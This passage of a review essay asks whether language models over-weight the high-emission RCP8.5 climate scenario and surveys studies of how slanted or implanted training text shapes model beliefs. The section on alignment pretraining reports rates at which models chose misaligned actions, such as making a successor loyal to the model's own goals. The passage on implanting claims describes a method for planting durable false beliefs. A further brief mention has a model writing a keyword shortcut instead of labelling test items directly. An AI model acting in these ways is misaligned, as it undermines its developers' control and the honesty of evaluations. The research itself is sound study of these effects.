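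That design left other explanations open. A few dozen of the papers had no retraction notice, some retractions came after the model's training data ended, and a request to rate quality does not directly ask about retraction. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, addressed most of these problems by using only papers retracted before October 2023, 161 in all, and asking three newer models directly whether each had been retracted. The models still labelled 82% to 88% of the papers as not retracted. All three correctly identified 14 of the same papers as retracted, compared with about 0.5 expected by chance, so they had evidently learned about some retractions in training. The models had no web access, and an assistant that could search for the papers might have found the notices.

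Studies that used RCP8.5 may still be correct about that scenario, and only its assessed likelihood has changed. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* compares different kinds of revision to medical guidance. Models' answers retained outdated content in 10.7% of cases where the strength or certainty of a recommendation had changed, compared with 3.0% where new guidance had only been added. A downgrade in a scenario's plausibility is the first kind of change, which models handled less well, although most of their answers still contained no outdated content.

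The lag also seems to shrink with time. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) tested twelve models on conclusions that experts had reversed. All twelve were nearly perfect on reversals settled long ago, but on recent ones GPT-4o was right 76% of the time and Claude Opus 4.5 was right 87% of the time. Some of the recent questions may have been harder. If the pattern holds for climate, models trained in 2026 should handle the retirement of SSP5-8.5 worse than models trained in 2030.

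A correction can also change a model's answers to one kind of question but not another. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and then continued training with a different answer. The models gave the new answer when asked for the cure, but when asked whether each answer was correct, they still confirmed the old one as well as the new one. Davidson and colleagues attribute this to the lack of any text stating that the old answer was wrong.

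Such text exists for SSP5-8.5, starting with the 2026 paper. But most later studies will probably use the new High scenario without mentioning the old one, adding a new answer to the training text without contradicting the old one. A model could then answer "about 3 °C" to an open question about warming and still say yes when a user asks whether RCP8.5 is business as usual. A test for scenario skew therefore needs both kinds of question.

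### What could break the link

A corpus also contains sentences that state directly how likely a scenario is, and a model could use them to override the raw frequencies. Meinke and Evans (2023), in *Tell, don't show*, illustrate the conflict with a request for London weather reports from 2050. A model could copy the temperatures of recent reports, or raise them because scientific papers in its training text describe global warming. (In this case copying the text would understate warming, so frequency matching does not always exaggerate.)

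They tested the conflict with invented profiles of teachers. In one version, 80% of the profiles from European countries described men and 80% of those from African countries described women. Models trained on the profiles roughly matched these proportions, even for European and African countries missing from the training set. The researchers then added statements that contradicted the pattern, for example that nearly all teachers in Italy are women. In the largest GPT-3 model, such statements multiplied the odds of the stated gender by about 1.7, which would raise a 20% chance to about 30%. A model that followed the statements would have reached about 90%. The effect was larger in one of the Llama 2 models, where it would raise a 20% chance to roughly 50%.

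By analogy, thousands of papers that use RCP8.5 could outweigh a few that call it implausible. The comparison is loose because the models dated from 2023 or earlier, Meinke and Evans added the statements in a short extra round of training, and the models answered without written reasoning. Explicit warnings about RCP8.5 have also been in print since at least 2017, so they are not especially rare.

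Models may also learn to give some sources more weight. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023) tested this by replacing the names of famous people with made-up aliases and training a model on questions and answers about them. The training data also included definitions of the aliases, each starting with one of two random strings that stood for its source. One source's definitions always agreed with the questions and answers, while the other's never did. The researchers then trained the model on new definitions from both sources, with no questions to check them against. Afterwards, the model answered questions about the new aliases better when the reliable source had defined them, so it had in effect learned to absorb more from text with that source's marker.

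The difference was small, though it grew with model size. In one test, definitions from a new source did better than those from the reliable one, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues could not explain why. Real corpora have no such clear markers, but a journal's layout or a newspaper's style might serve the same purpose.

Giving more weight to reliable sources would reduce the influence of the copied press releases and the campaign leaflets. It would do less to reduce the influence of RCP8.5, because the scenario is most prominent in peer-reviewed journals and IPCC reports. A model that favoured those sources would give more weight to the warnings about RCP8.5, but also to the thousands of studies that rely on it.

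Reasoning before answering gives the explicit statements a better chance of shaping the answer. A model that writes out its steps can note that the question names no scenario, recall what current policies imply, and set the highest pathway aside. But a model can have the relevant facts in memory and still fail to use them. Hu and colleagues tested models on 2,925 questions that asked them to choose between two similar scientists. Each description ended with a fact that ruled one of them out. Error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37% across eight combinations of model and reasoning setting, and many of the errors came from models that answered correctly when asked about the deciding fact on its own.

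Kalai and colleagues give a simple case where reasoning helps. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the letter D in "DEEPSEEK", while DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out and got it right. But spelling needs no knowledge of the world. When a model reasons about future warming without looking anything up, each step relies on what it learned in training, and a skewed idea of which future is normal could distort its reasoning from the first step.

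Post-training can make a model's answers differ from its training text. According to Kalai and colleagues, it reduces some errors that base models copy from that text, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Human raters can recognise these errors, but they are less likely to object to a figure from RCP8.5, which looks like mainstream science and often comes from a respectable journal.

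Some post-training incentives could increase a skew. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". A model graded this way scores best by giving its most probable answer. In the invented example, it would answer 4.4 °C without qualification instead of reporting a spread of 40%, 30% and 30%, unless the answer key is based on likelihoods and training on it corrects the weights.

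Web search lets an assistant look beyond its training text, but it can retrieve a study from 2015 as easily as the 2026 paper. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, a single outdated document in the prompt overturned 74 of 83 medical answers that GPT-5.5 had got right without it. On software questions, outdated documents overturned a smaller share of correct answers, 17% to 35% depending on the model.

But information in the prompt does not always override what a model learned in training. *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) asked 13 models to judge whether users' requests were safe. Explanations of unfamiliar slang and recent events improved the judgements, but the models mostly kept applying their default idea of safety when the prompt defined it differently. If the same is true of climate questions, an old paper in the prompt might change an assistant's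 answer on a detail it is unsure of, while a user's instruction to treat RCP8.5 as improbable might have little effect on a default firmly established in training.

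## Do models trained on slanted text become slanted?

Training on slanted text usually moves a model in the direction of the slant, but the amount of text poorly predicts how far the model moves. Researchers have found this with political opinions, descriptions of AI behaviour and invented facts. None of them varied the amount of climate scenario text, so their results apply to RCP8.5 only by analogy, and some analogies are much closer than others.

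### Political opinions in training data and in answers

Most AI companies keep their training data private, which makes it hard to compare a model with the text it was trained on. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, avoided this problem by studying three families of open models, OLMo 3, Falcon2 and Pythia, whose corpora do not overlap. In a 2026 revision, they analysed between 145,000 and 474,000 English documents from each of six datasets, four from pretraining or midtraining and two from OLMo's post-training.

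Two language models first sorted the documents into left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral. On average, 5.4% of documents in the pretraining and midtraining datasets leaned left or right, compared with about 2.5% in the post-training datasets. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset, by factors ranging from 1.66 in OLMo's midtraining data to 6.29 in its post-training example conversations. In a check against news articles that people had labelled, the sorting missed left-leaning articles more often than right-leaning ones, so the real imbalance may be larger.

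A left-right label doesn't show what a document argues for. Another language model therefore recorded whether documents supported or opposed eight policies, such as expanded social welfare, limits on migration and environmental protection. Each dataset then received a score for each policy:

(supporting − opposing) / (supporting + opposing)

The score runs from −1 to 1. Ceron and colleagues scored the models comparably by asking them to agree or disagree with 239 statements from European voting-advice tools. They collected 2,160 answers per statement by varying the wording and repeating each prompt. Across the eight policies, the scores of the models and their training data had an average correlation of 0.88, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none.

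Environmental protection (here including climate action, green energy and limits on emissions) is the policy most closely related to climate scenarios. Supporting documents outnumbered opposing ones by 839 to 217 in the sample from Falcon2's corpus and by 1,061 to 313 in Pythia's, giving scores of 0.59 and 0.54. In example conversations for training OLMo as an assistant, the count was 304 to 9, a score of 0.94. The models' answers generally favoured environmental protection too. But someone can support wind power whether they expect 2 °C of warming or 5 °C, so a model could learn this attitude without learning anything about the likelihood of RCP8.5.

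Each correlation is also based on only eight points, so even Falcon2's 0.88 is weaker evidence than it seems. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.46 to 0.98. For Pythia, which gave many invalid answers, the correlation is 0.66 and the interval runs from −0.09 to 0.93, so there may be no relationship.

The eight policies are not independent either, since people who favour one left-leaning policy tend to favour the rest. Suppose a model took the left-leaning side on all eight with equal strength, whatever its corpus contained. By the published counts, its answers would have a correlation of about 0.91 with Falcon2's corpus, slightly higher than the 0.88 for Falcon2's own answers. The study therefore can't distinguish a model that has absorbed the balance of text on each policy from one that simply leans left. The corpora are also so similar, with an average correlation of 0.96, that a model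 would probably match another model's corpus about as well as its own.

Law and order drew the weakest stance in most of the datasets and from most of the models, which hints at a closer match. OLMo's base model already had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.92 with its training data, so the lean was there before post-training. Ceron and colleagues say that none of this shows that changing the data would change the model.

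### Adding slanted news in measured amounts

To test cause and effect, researchers have to change the text and see whether the answers follow. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, did so in one part of a study for *Nature*. They gave Llama 2 13B, an open model that had seen little Chinese, further pretraining on one of three sets of Chinese documents:

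- news articles that the government had scripted
- other articles from state-controlled media, matched to the first set by subject and date
- a random sample of Chinese web text

They then asked each version 144 questions about China's leaders, institutions and political system. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave answers in Chinese that were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no change. All three sets made the answers more favourable, but the scripted articles had the largest effect. Since the second set covered similar events, the wording and slant of the scripted articles must have mattered as well as their subject.

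The 80% figure measures how often answers shifted, not how far, but some shifts were large. Asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it is. After training on 64,000 scripted articles, the model answered that China is a democratic country.

A few thousand documents would probably change a model's view of climate change less. Llama 2 had little Chinese text to offset the new articles, whereas any large English corpus contains a lot of climate writing, including warnings about RCP8.5. Waight and colleagues expect an institution to influence models most when it produces a great deal of text, words its key ideas consistently, and writes in a language that is rare in training data. The RCP8.5 literature is large and consistent, since tens of thousands of studies use the same label and many repeat the same few figures, but so much of it is in English. The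 experiment also measured praise and criticism, which a model could learn without changing any estimate of what will happen.

### Training from scratch on good and bad AI behaviour

RCP8.5 studies enter a model's training from the beginning, mixed in with everything else. The closest experiment to that situation concerns text about AI itself. Much online writing about AI describes systems that deceive people or seize power, and some researchers worry that a model may learn from it how an AI is supposed to behave. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by pretraining models with 6.9 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) on about 550 billion tokens. They compared four versions:

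- The unfiltered version had ordinary web text, including whatever it said about AI.
- For the filtered version, they removed documents that matched a list of AI-related terms, about 9% of the pretraining data, and repeated other documents to make up the length.
- Another version had the ordinary text plus machine-written documents in which AI systems behave badly, amounting to about 1% of the training data.
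- The last version had the same amount of added text, but its AI systems behave well.

Adding documents to raise their share in this way is called upsampling. The researchers then told each model that it was an AI and gave it 4,174 choices between two actions. In each choice, one action was misaligned, meaning contrary to what the model's developers or users would want. In one, the model designs its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the model's own.

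The added documents described situations like those in 2,671 of the questions, with about 2,800 documents of each kind per question. The other 1,503 questions came from textbook material that the researchers had held back, so they test whether the effect spreads. The table shows how often each version chose the misaligned action. The post-trained models all had the same post-training and were prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless.

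| Version | Base model, matching questions | Base model, held-out questions | Post-trained, matching questions | Post-trained, held-out questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 34% | 31% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 28% | 23% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% | 21% | 15% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% | 9% | 7% |

Adding good examples worked far better than removing text about AI, even though the filter removed about nine times as much text as the researchers added. Doing both lowered the base model's rate to 4% on each set of questions. A model trained on little text about AI has few examples to follow in a dilemma, while the added documents showed an AI considering the bad option and rejecting it. The effect of the good examples extended to the held-out questions and persisted after post-training.

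The bad examples had a much smaller effect, raising the rate by only 6 points, to 51%, on matching questions and not changing it on held-out ones. A model choosing at random would score about the same, so the rise may reflect confusion as much as a learned expectation that AI systems misbehave.

These results are hard to reconcile with a simple frequency rule, under which a model's choices match the share of good and bad examples in the relevant text. Under that rule, good examples would have to make up 80% of the relevant text to cut the rate from 45% to 9%, because the remaining 20% would contribute 0.2 × 45% = 9%. An equal amount of bad examples should then have raised the rate to 9% + 80% = 89%, but the actual figure was 51%. By analogy, doubling the amount of RCP8.5 text in a corpus need not make a model anywhere near twice as confident in RCP8.5.

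One possible explanation is that the unfiltered corpus already contained so much discussion of dangerous AI that more of it added little new information. If so, another thousand RCP8.5 papers might also make little difference to a model that has already seen tens of thousands.

Saturation cannot fully explain the asymmetry, because bad examples had a stronger effect when they came later in training, even though the corpus was just as full of dangerous AI systems. Tice and colleagues also trained versions that saw the bad examples only during midtraining, with about a tenth as much added text as before. These base models chose the misaligned action 67% of the time on matching questions and 60% on held-out ones. When the bad examples came later still, in a short extra round of training, the rates were 74% and 68%. Good examples also had a stronger effect when they came late, cutting the rate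 on matching questions to 6% in midtraining and 1% in the extra round, so some of the asymmetry remained.

Bad examples could leave a model better or worse behaved after post-training, depending on when it saw them. The model that had seen them throughout its training ended up better behaved than the unfiltered one, at 21% against 34%. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target. The models that saw the bad examples only late remained worse than the unfiltered one, at 42% to 43%.

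The science-heavy midtraining mix is therefore especially important for RCP8.5, because climate papers may influence a model more there than their share of the whole corpus would suggest. The type of document may matter too. Tice and colleagues found that adding fiction with admirable AI characters helped much less than adding documents about specific high-stakes decisions. They suggest this is because stories contain a lot of plot and scenery, and because the other documents were closer to the test questions.

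The exact figures are tentative. Training each version cost roughly $35,000, so the researchers trained each one only once and cannot say how much the results would vary between runs. The models were small by current standards, and the tests were single questions with two options. The questions also asked the models how they themselves would act. Questions about future warming are about the outside world, and learning to act as a well-behaved assistant does not teach a model anything about coal use in 2080.

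### How firmly can documents implant a claim?

A model's choice between two options is weak evidence of how firmly it holds a view. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) measured how firmly models hold false claims after synthetic document finetuning. In this method, a language model writes thousands of articles, textbook passages and papers that all treat a claim as true, and researchers then train another model on them. Slocum and colleagues tested 24 false claims one at a time, training Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 such documents per claim, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

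The researchers first tested whether the trained models used a false claim when nobody mentioned it. One set of documents taught that cakes bake at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. The researchers then asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how fast its ovens wear out. For most claims, the trained models relied on the false version in such tasks. A model that had not been trained on the documents did the same when its prompt asserted the claim.

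The difference appeared when Slocum and colleagues challenged the models. They told the models that they had been trained on something false, asked them to find errors in a passage containing the claim, and had a second model argue against them for four turns. Models given the claim only in their prompt often gave it up, while the trained models mostly kept it and often tried to persuade their opponent in the debate. In the one reasoning model the researchers tested, reasoning longer before answering made almost no difference.

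Finally, they applied probes to the models' activations. Ordinary probes classified most of the implanted claims as true. A stricter probe, whose training examples included other true and false implanted claims, classified more of the claims as false. The table compares the four kinds of claim.

| Kind of claim | Example | Did it hold under challenge? | Did the stricter probe identify it as false? |
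|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group of countries in January 2025 | Mostly | No |
| Event before the training data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV tour in 2022 | Mostly | In 2 of 5 cases |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Mostly | Yes |
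| Obvious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often not | Yes |

Training probably instills plausible claims more deeply because they conflict with less of what the model has already learned. If a golfer had turned down a contract, almost nothing else would have to be different, but an inverse cube law of gravity would make most of physics and astronomy wrong. A model that starts checking the gravity claim therefore soon runs into contradictions. The first row is weaker evidence than it looks because models often treated these events as believable before being trained on them.

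The gravity claim also shows that a model can hold a belief in one setting and reject it in another. The trained model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but could identify the law as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

The claim that RCP8.5 is business as usual looks more like the plausible cases than the gravity one. It is technical, it appeared in the 2011 paper that introduced the scenario, and a model could accept it without giving up any basic science. If a model learned it, Slocum and colleagues' results suggest that a user might have trouble arguing the model out of it.

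But their method made the claim much easier to learn than real text would. All 40,000 documents were consistent with each other, while climate writers have argued about RCP8.5 for years. Training on the documents also came last, after post-training, and Tice and colleagues' results suggest that text used later in training has more influence. And each claim was either true or false, so the experiment does not show whether documents can move a model's probability for a scenario from 3% to 40%, the kind of error that scenario skew might cause.

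Later work has tried to make models believe claims in a prompt more firmly. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained models on documents that treated the facts listed in a prompt as true. These models kept to the listed facts better than ordinary models did, but they still gave in to push-back more readily than models trained on 10,000 documents about a single fact. An outdated RCP8.5 study that an assistant finds through web search may therefore spoil one answer, but the error is likely to be easier to correct than a view learned in training.

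Implanted claims do not always affect a model's behaviour as widely as the cake temperature did. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* (ICML 2026) trained models on synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and excessive medical diagnosis. The models' sentiment changed on directly related questions but not on loosely related ones, and their behaviour in other tasks did not change. The results may differ because an oven program needs a baking temperature, while few tasks need an opinion of the gig economy. Many climate tasks need an assumption about warming, so a belief about RCP8.5 would have more chances to affect a model's work.

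The same study found that training on conversations with a liberal or conservative speaker had a wider effect. It changed the models' answers to political questions, had a weaker effect on more distant subjects, and still changed their results on a test of gender bias. Training a model to give slanted replies as its own may therefore affect a wider range of its answers than training it on slanted documents.

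### Text that never states the belief

Few RCP8.5 papers explicitly say that the scenario is likely. Many take a very hot world as their setting and describe what happens to fish, crops or coasts. So it matters whether a model can pick up a belief that its training text only implies. An October 2026 study of beliefs about the self gives some evidence that it can.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, started from a theory in cognitive behavioural therapy that a core belief about oneself, such as being incapable, shapes what a person notices, how they react to events and how they explain them. They had a language model write about 340 short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus, from the perspective of each of six beliefs: being worthless, unlovable or incapable, and the opposite of each. At most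 1.2% of the reactions contained words that named the belief. They then trained ten open models, with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, on the reactions for one belief at a time.

To see how far the belief had spread, the researchers used a questionnaire written by clinicians. Each item describes a situation and offers six replies, one for each belief. They counted only items on topics the training had not covered, such as general rules for living or explanations of events. Before training, the models chose any given belief 16.7% of the time on average, as they would by chance. Afterwards, they chose the trained belief 31% to 41% of the time, depending on the model.

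The belief also affected an unrelated task. Models trained on the reactions of someone who feels incapable were more likely to answer "I don't know" to factual questions than models trained on the opposite belief. On questions that both could answer correctly, they said "I don't know" 2.7 to 5.6 times as often. When the researchers removed that option, the two versions got about the same number right, so the training had changed the models' willingness to answer, not their knowledge.

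Presenting the same sentences differently weakened the effect but did not remove it. In Llama 3.1 8B, the trained belief rose by 22 points when the sentences were the model's own replies, 16.5 points when they were another person's thoughts, and about 11 points when they were examples on a therapy worksheet. The models' judgements of people who never appeared in the training text also shifted. This suggests that a model may still learn the view behind a statement that is attributed to someone else or labelled as an example. A label such as "under RCP8.5" might also give only partial protection, though it states a condition rather than naming a speaker.

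When the researchers replaced some of the training replies with replies reflecting another belief, the models' preference for the trained belief became less distinct than when the replacements were neutral. If climate text works the same way, papers based on a moderate scenario would offset RCP8.5 more than the same number of papers on unrelated subjects would.

Of these experiments, this one has the subject furthest from climate forecasting. A sense of being incapable is an attitude that can affect any answer, while the likelihood of RCP8.5 is a single estimate about the world. The training was also short, came at the end and used mostly conversation, the format that had the largest effect. Part of the shift was a general preference for replies of the trained kind. When Wu and colleagues corrected for how much Llama 3.1 8B favoured each reply in a neutral context, the rise fell from 22 points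 to 6 and was no longer specific to the trained belief. They did not test whether evidence against a belief would weaken it, so the study does not show how a model that had learned to treat RCP8.5 as the normal future would respond to the 2026 paper that called such emissions implausible.

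## Do language models overstate climate risks?

Some models rate uncertain claims about climate impacts as better established than the IPCC does. There is much less evidence that they overestimate warming or damage. GPT-5's estimate of warming so far was close to the observed figure, and two other recent models gave lower estimates of ice loss by 2050 than a panel of human experts. Nobody appears to have published a test of the probability that models assign to RCP8.5, the estimate that the overrepresentation of extreme scenarios would affect most directly.

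### More confident than the IPCC

The IPCC attaches a confidence level, such as low, medium or high, to many of its findings. For *AI sees Climate Change as Hotter than Human Experts* (2025), Tenzin Tamang, a doctoral researcher at City University of Hong Kong, asked OpenAI's GPT models how confident they were in statements about climate impacts from the IPCC's 2023 Synthesis Report. The models answered once directly and once in the role of a climate scientist. Tamang reports that they generally gave higher ratings than the IPCC, especially in the scientist role. The published summaries of the study don't give the size of the gap, which could be a tenth of a confidence level or a whole one.

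The IPCC bases its confidence ratings on the amount and quality of evidence and on how far experts agree, not on how severe an impact would be or how likely an emissions scenario is. If the IPCC has medium confidence that a fishery would collapse under SSP5-8.5, a model that rates the confidence as high has overrated the evidence for that conditional statement, but it may still predict future emissions accurately.

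All of the statements Tamang chose described impacts, so any overconfidence looked like alarm. If Tamang had included findings that some feared impact is small, the same overconfidence about those findings would have looked like complacency.

Tamang's second study, part of the doctoral thesis *Climate in the Machine* (2025), compared models that overestimated with one that did not. It mapped the models' written responses using word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place words with similar uses close together. The overestimating models' responses focused more on risk, covered a narrower range of concepts and arranged them more hierarchically.

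This fits the idea that some models have learned to treat climate change mainly as a danger. But the analysis covers the models' output, not their internal activations, so it may have measured the same tendency twice. A model that writes a lot about risk could easily rate risks highly too, whatever the cause. The comparison model shows that a language model can do this task without overestimating.

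### Guessing the IPCC's confidence levels

A larger series of tests uses ClimateX, a collection of 8,094 sentences from the IPCC's three main reports of 2021 and 2022, each labelled with the IPCC's confidence level. In *CLIMATEX* (2023), Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth hid the labels of 300 sentences and asked three models to supply them. Unlike Tamang, they asked for the IPCC's level, so a wrong answer shows poor knowledge of the IPCC's judgement and not necessarily a different view of the climate.

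The table shows the average answers on a scale from 0 (low) to 3 (very high). The models saw four worked examples before answering. The last column shows the averages for three college-educated volunteers who were not scientists.

| IPCC confidence | Correct score | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Cohere Command-XL | Volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 | 1.12 | 1.06 | 1.82 | 1.46 |
| Medium | 1 | 1.25 | 1.41 | 2.00 | 1.50 |
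| High | 2 | 1.64 | 1.88 | 2.36 | 1.89 |
| Very high | 3 | 1.77 | 1.98 | 2.55 | 1.88 |

GPT-4 placed the least certain statements about one confidence level too high and the most certain ones about one level too low. Part of this follows from the scale, since any mistake about a low-confidence statement has to be too high and any mistake about a very-high-confidence one has to be too low. Someone who picked levels at random would average 1.5 in every row. GPT-4 did better, with 47% correct against 25% for random guessing and 36% for the volunteers, but its mistakes followed the same pattern.

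GPT-4's ratings were also slightly too high overall, because it overrated medium-confidence statements by 0.41 and underrated high-confidence ones by only 0.12. Command-XL overrated statements much more, by about 0.7 of a level overall. However, it also assigned high confidence to nonsense sentences and false statements on other subjects, so its overconfidence was not specific to climate.

Recalling text from training probably helped the models. GPT-3.5 told the levels apart about twice as well in the 2021 report as in the two 2022 reports, and the 2021 report came out before its training data ended. Lacombe and colleagues took this as a strong sign that the models were recalling the text, but the reports also cover different subjects, which could explain some of the gap.

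### Newer models on the same test

These results are now mainly of historical interest, but accuracy on the test changed little over the next two years. Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025) repeated the test with newer systems, including reasoning models, in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*. The average error in the table is measured in confidence levels, and a plus sign means overconfidence.

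| Model | Correct answers | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.7% | +0.07 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, best reasoning length | 45.0% | +0.27 |
| GPT-4o | 44.0% | +0.28 |
| Llama 3 8B | 41.1% | 0.00 |
| Llama 3 70B | 36.2% | +0.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search | 89.3% | +0.03 |

Most models again overrated the low- and medium-confidence statements. Errors in opposite directions cancel out, so a model can have an average error near zero and still be inaccurate. Llama 3 8B had no overall bias but got most of its answers wrong.

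In another 2025 test by Stony Brook University and Brookhaven National Laboratory on ClimateX, GPT-4.5-preview did better than three older GPT-4 models, but the highest accuracy was only 51.3% (*LLMs Performance Evaluation*, 2025). With 300 statements, chance can move a score by about 6 percentage points either way, so the gap between GPT-4's 47% in 2023 and the best results of 2025 is too small to count as clear progress.

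Lacombe and colleagues varied how much text Gemini 2.5 Flash could write before answering and found that longer reasoning did not solve the problem. Accuracy rose from 41.7% with no reasoning to 45.0% with a little, fell to 35.7% with more, and returned to 41.7% at the maximum. Over the first part of that range, the model's average confidence rose from 6% above the correct average to 21% above it. They varied the length only for this model, so other reasoning models may behave differently.

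The test also contains clues that have little to do with climate knowledge. OpenAI's o3 wrote a short program to label the 300 statements instead of labeling them directly. The program looked for particular words, such as "very likely" for high confidence and "suggest" for medium, and got 40.7% right, more than the volunteers. A small language model that Lacombe and colleagues trained on the remaining ClimateX sentences got 53.7%, more than every large model without web search.

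With web search, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 89.3% of the time. Lacombe and colleagues conclude that access to evidence matters more than reasoning. But the IPCC's reports are online with the confidence levels printed after the sentences, so the model could have looked up the answers.

In *Can Reasoning LLMs Synthesize Complex Climate Statements?*, Lu (2025) collected 612 conclusions from the same round of IPCC reports and gave models the paragraphs of evidence that led up to each one, with the confidence level hidden. DeepSeek-R1 chose the correct level (low, medium or high) 66% of the time, o3-mini 65% and GPT-4o 58%. When the models were given only the conclusion and its place in the report, their scores fell to 57%, 58% and 41%.

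The models evidently made some use of the evidence. But about 55% of the conclusions were labeled "high", so a program that always answered "high" would have scored nearly as well as the two reasoning models did without the evidence.

### Dropping the limits of a finding

Models can also overstate a finding when they summarise it. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the scientific abstracts and articles they were based on. They looked for three changes that make a conclusion broader:

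- replacing a measured group with a whole category, as in "the treatment helps patients"
- moving a result from the past tense to the present
- turning a result into a recommendation

Among 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion of this kind. The number rose to 89 in summaries by Llama 3.3 70B, 65 in those by ChatGPT-4o and 46 in those by DeepSeek. The counts for Claude models were closest to that of the abstracts, at 31 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 40 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

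Telling the models to avoid inaccuracies made most of them worse. DeepSeek's count rose from 46 to 87 and ChatGPT-4o's from 65 to 80, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 31 to 24. For full medical articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries experts wrote for a medical newsletter.

Chatbots could also drop the limits on climate projections. For example, a chatbot might shorten the invented sentence "In simulations under RCP8.5, catches fell by 30%" to "Climate change reduces catches by 30%", which omits the simulations and the scenario and changes the past tense to the present. Peters and Chin-Yee did not check whether models kept such conditions, so it is unknown how often summaries drop "under RCP8.5". Their results do show that a model can omit a limit stated in the text it is summarizing, whatever the balance of its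 training data.

### Opinions about climate change

Some researchers have studied models' attitudes to climate change, which are easier to ask about than probabilities. In *AI and Climate Change Discourse*, Locatelli, Dutenhefner and colleagues (2025) asked several models questions from the People's Climate Vote 2024, an international survey by the United Nations Development Programme and Oxford. The models' answers covered a wide range of opinion and sometimes differed sharply from the human majority, but showed no significant bias towards any demographic group.

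*How Large Language Models Systematically Misrepresent American Climate Opinions* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models predict Americans' climate opinions. It gave six models the demographic profiles of 978 people who had taken a national survey, had them predict each person's answers to 20 questions, and compared the predictions with the real answers. The models tended to overstate the concern of less concerned groups and understate the concern of more concerned ones. Their predictions varied 28% less than the real answers.

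Any good predictor would produce some of that narrowing, because people with identical profiles disagree and a best guess cannot capture their differences. The errors for particular groups are more revealing, and they include both overestimates and underestimates of concern. All six models underestimated women's concern. They overestimated concern among Black respondents on average, and underestimated it most among people who called themselves very conservative. Among conservatives more broadly, Llama 3 overestimated concern and GPT-5 underestimated it.

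Neither study measured beliefs about risk, and a model can predict public opinion correctly without sharing it.

### Estimates of warming and its effects

In *Climate Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Kuznetsov, Grassi and colleagues (2025) found no sign that models overstate the warming that has already happened, which one might expect them to do if they had absorbed an exaggerated picture of climate change. They asked models, without web access, how much July temperatures had changed at points across the world's land between 1950–1974 and 2000–2024. GPT-5's answers averaged 0.96 °C, slightly below the 1.05 °C in a standard reconstruction of past weather, but its answers for individual places had almost no correlation with the real pattern of change.

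Kuznetsov and colleagues suggest that writers rarely discuss temperature trends at single locations. By contrast, the amount of global warming to date is one of the most frequently stated facts about the climate, and most texts give roughly the same, correct figure.

*Exploring Large Language Models for Climate Forecasting* (2024) found that ChatGPT-4o's rainfall predictions for the next 15 days and the next 12 months stayed close to historical averages, even when the prompt included forecasts from a specialised model. Predicting rainfall up to a year ahead is very different from predicting warming by 2100, but the result is hard to reconcile with a general preference for extremes.

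The closest test of beliefs about future climate is *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026), which had language models take part in a Delphi study. In a Delphi study, experts give separate estimates, read an anonymous summary of each other's reasons and then revise. Lorenz and Fritz repeated a 2019 study by Bamber, Kopp and others that had asked 22 ice-sheet experts how much melting ice would raise the sea. Five copies of GPT-5.1, and separately five of Claude Opus 4.1, played specialists such as an Antarctic geophysicist and an ice-sheet modeller.

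On a path towards 5 °C of warming, both models' median for 2050 was about 65 millimetres, roughly half the human experts' 120. For 2300, GPT-5.1's median was still about half the experts' figure, while Claude Opus 4.1's was close to it. Either the models understated the danger or the experts overstated it. The second reading has some support, because GPT-5.1's medians fell by a further 11% to 28% when Lorenz and Fritz added observations published after the original 2019 study. That study was probably in the training data, which makes it more striking that the models did not simply repeat its figures.

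These studies don't test for scenario skew. Answers about past warming don't depend on future emissions, and Lorenz and Fritz stated the warming path in the prompt. A model that gave RCP8.5 a 40% chance could have produced the same answers. Existing climate benchmarks may be poorly suited to finding such errors, since *LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change* (2026) finds a mismatch between what they test and what users need. A direct test would ask a model for the probability of RCP8.5 and, without naming a scenario, for its estimate of warming by 2100. It would also need current models, because even the newest ones in these studies date from 2025.

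### What could make a model overconfident?

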